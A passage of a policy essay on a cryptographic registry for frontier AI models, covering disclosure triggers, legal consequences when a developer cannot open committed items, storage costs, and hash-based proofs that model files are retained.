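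| Event | Who decides | What opens | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody needs to. The regulator can postpone it once, with published reasons | Test summaries and methods, then older documents | The public |
| A serious incident | The regulator | The safety plan, relevant tests and the version in use at the time | The regulator's investigators first, then the public with redactions |
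| A court order | A judge | Only the items relevant to the case | The parties' lawyers and experts, under a duty of confidentiality |
| Public models become as capable | An independent panel that tests both | Transcripts of dangerous requests, and perhaps the weights | The public |

A fixed disclosure date is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can check whether the developer has missed it. It is also the least flexible, because nobody knows in 2026 how dangerous a transcript will be in 2029.

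The law has to define what counts as an incident. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US House bill from Rep. Trahan's office, includes theft of or unauthorised changes to a frontier model's weights, loss of control of the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It excludes harm that a model caused together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. If a registry used this definition, investigators might have to read the file to find out whether the model materially contributed, and so whether an incident had occurred. Reasonable suspicion should therefore be enough for the regulator to open the file to its own staff, but publication should require a higher standard.

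A judge can already order a company to produce documents. The registry makes the order more precise because its manifest numbers each item. A plaintiff could ask for items 14 and 15 instead of "all documents concerning safety", and the judge could recompute the leaf hashes for those two items without seeing the rest of the file. The plaintiff must know that the items exist before asking for them, so the public record should at least list the kinds of item in the file.

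The last event comes from Tang's August 2026 proposal, which would release a model once public models match or exceed it on every tracked risk. This makes sense for dangerous information, which does little extra harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. But if the developer tracks ten risks and public models catch up on nine, the file stays closed. The developer also shouldn't be able to add risks to the list later. The panel could require that several downloadable models have matched the registered model on each test for six months, and the registry could set a latest opening date in case they never do. Supplier lists and personal data should be exempt, since they don't become harmless when other models improve.

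### What a failed opening should mean

An opening fails if the developer refuses, has lost the file or salt, or produces something that doesn't match the commitment. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement can also make the refusal itself a violation. They recommend a gradual response to ambiguous findings that starts with a request for clarification and can escalate to a focused investigation and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of computing clusters.

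A registry law could apply these ideas as follows.

1. The regulator names the item that failed and gives the developer 30 days to look for a backup or explain the mismatch. The cause may be as simple as an altered line ending.
2. If the developer still can't open the item, it pays a fine, whatever the reason. It promised to keep the file openable, and nobody has to prove that it meant to cheat.
3. In a civil case, the court presumes that the missing item would have supported the other side's claim. The developer can rebut this with other evidence, such as a copy that it gave to an auditor at the time.
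4. If somebody deliberately destroyed the item, prosecutors can bring a separate case, in which they have to prove intent.

The presumption is needed because a fine alone could leave deletion profitable. Suppose a test report would cost the developer $200 million in damages and the fine for losing it is $5 million. Without the presumption, the developer saves $195 million by losing the report. Ordinary American law doesn't fully solve this, because in federal civil cases a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only after finding that the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it.

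The presumption should apply only to the item that the developer failed to open. If a developer opens nine test reports and can't open the tenth, the nine are still good evidence. A document that doesn't match its commitment may still be genuine, and a court can consider it along with emails and testimony, but the developer shouldn't be able to cite the commitment as proof of the document's date or contents.

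### Keeping the file openable

The salts are the smallest parts of the file and the easiest to lose. A developer can derive them all from one master key, much as Perry and Zhukov derive every salt from one secret key for each country. The developer should store its key in several places. It can also give the regulator a copy of all the salts on the day it files, since they don't help anyone reconstruct the weights.

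Storing a 2 TB model costs about $480 a year at 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage. Three copies for 30 years would cost about $43,000, far less than 1 percent of the cost of training a leading model. Records of what users asked are harder to keep, mainly because they may include medical or government secrets. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing these records would add at most about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing them. To protect privacy, they suggest keeping the data for only a few days, letting large customers store their own, or keeping only a random sample.

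Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all models that it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Outsiders can't check such a promise, but a 2026 proposal for "proof of retention" described a way to let them. The developer would regularly publish a short proof that it still has the file matching the registered value. Nobody would receive a copy of the file, so the proof would create no extra copy for thieves to steal.

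Here is a simple way to do it with ordinary hashes. When the developer files the model, an inspector at its office picks 30 secret random numbers. For each number R, the inspector computes

answer = H(R ‖ salts ‖ file)

and publishes a hash of the answer. Every year the inspector reveals one of the numbers, and the developer has a day to publish the answer. Anyone can hash it and compare the result with the value from the filing date. If the developer has lost even one byte of the file or one salt, it can't compute the answer. R has to come first. If it came last, the developer could process the file once, save the hash function's internal state, which is tiny, and delete the file.

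At nine minutes per hash on sixteen cores, the inspector would need about four and a half hours to prepare all 30 answers. But a corrupt inspector could give the developer the numbers in advance. Cryptographers have designed more complicated schemes, called proofs of retrievability, some of which let anyone ask a new question at any time.

As with an encrypted deposit, somebody has to check at the start that the file is a working model and not just zeros. The proof shows only that the developer had the file on the day of the proof, so models that a regulator might need after a bankruptcy still require a split-key deposit.

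The hash function may also weaken over several decades. Philippe and colleagues suggest making new commitments with a new combination of functions if doubts arise. In a registry, an inspector would confirm that the file matches the old root, compute a new root from the same copy and record both roots in the public log. The inspector must do this while the old function is still secure, because afterwards a match with the old root would prove little.
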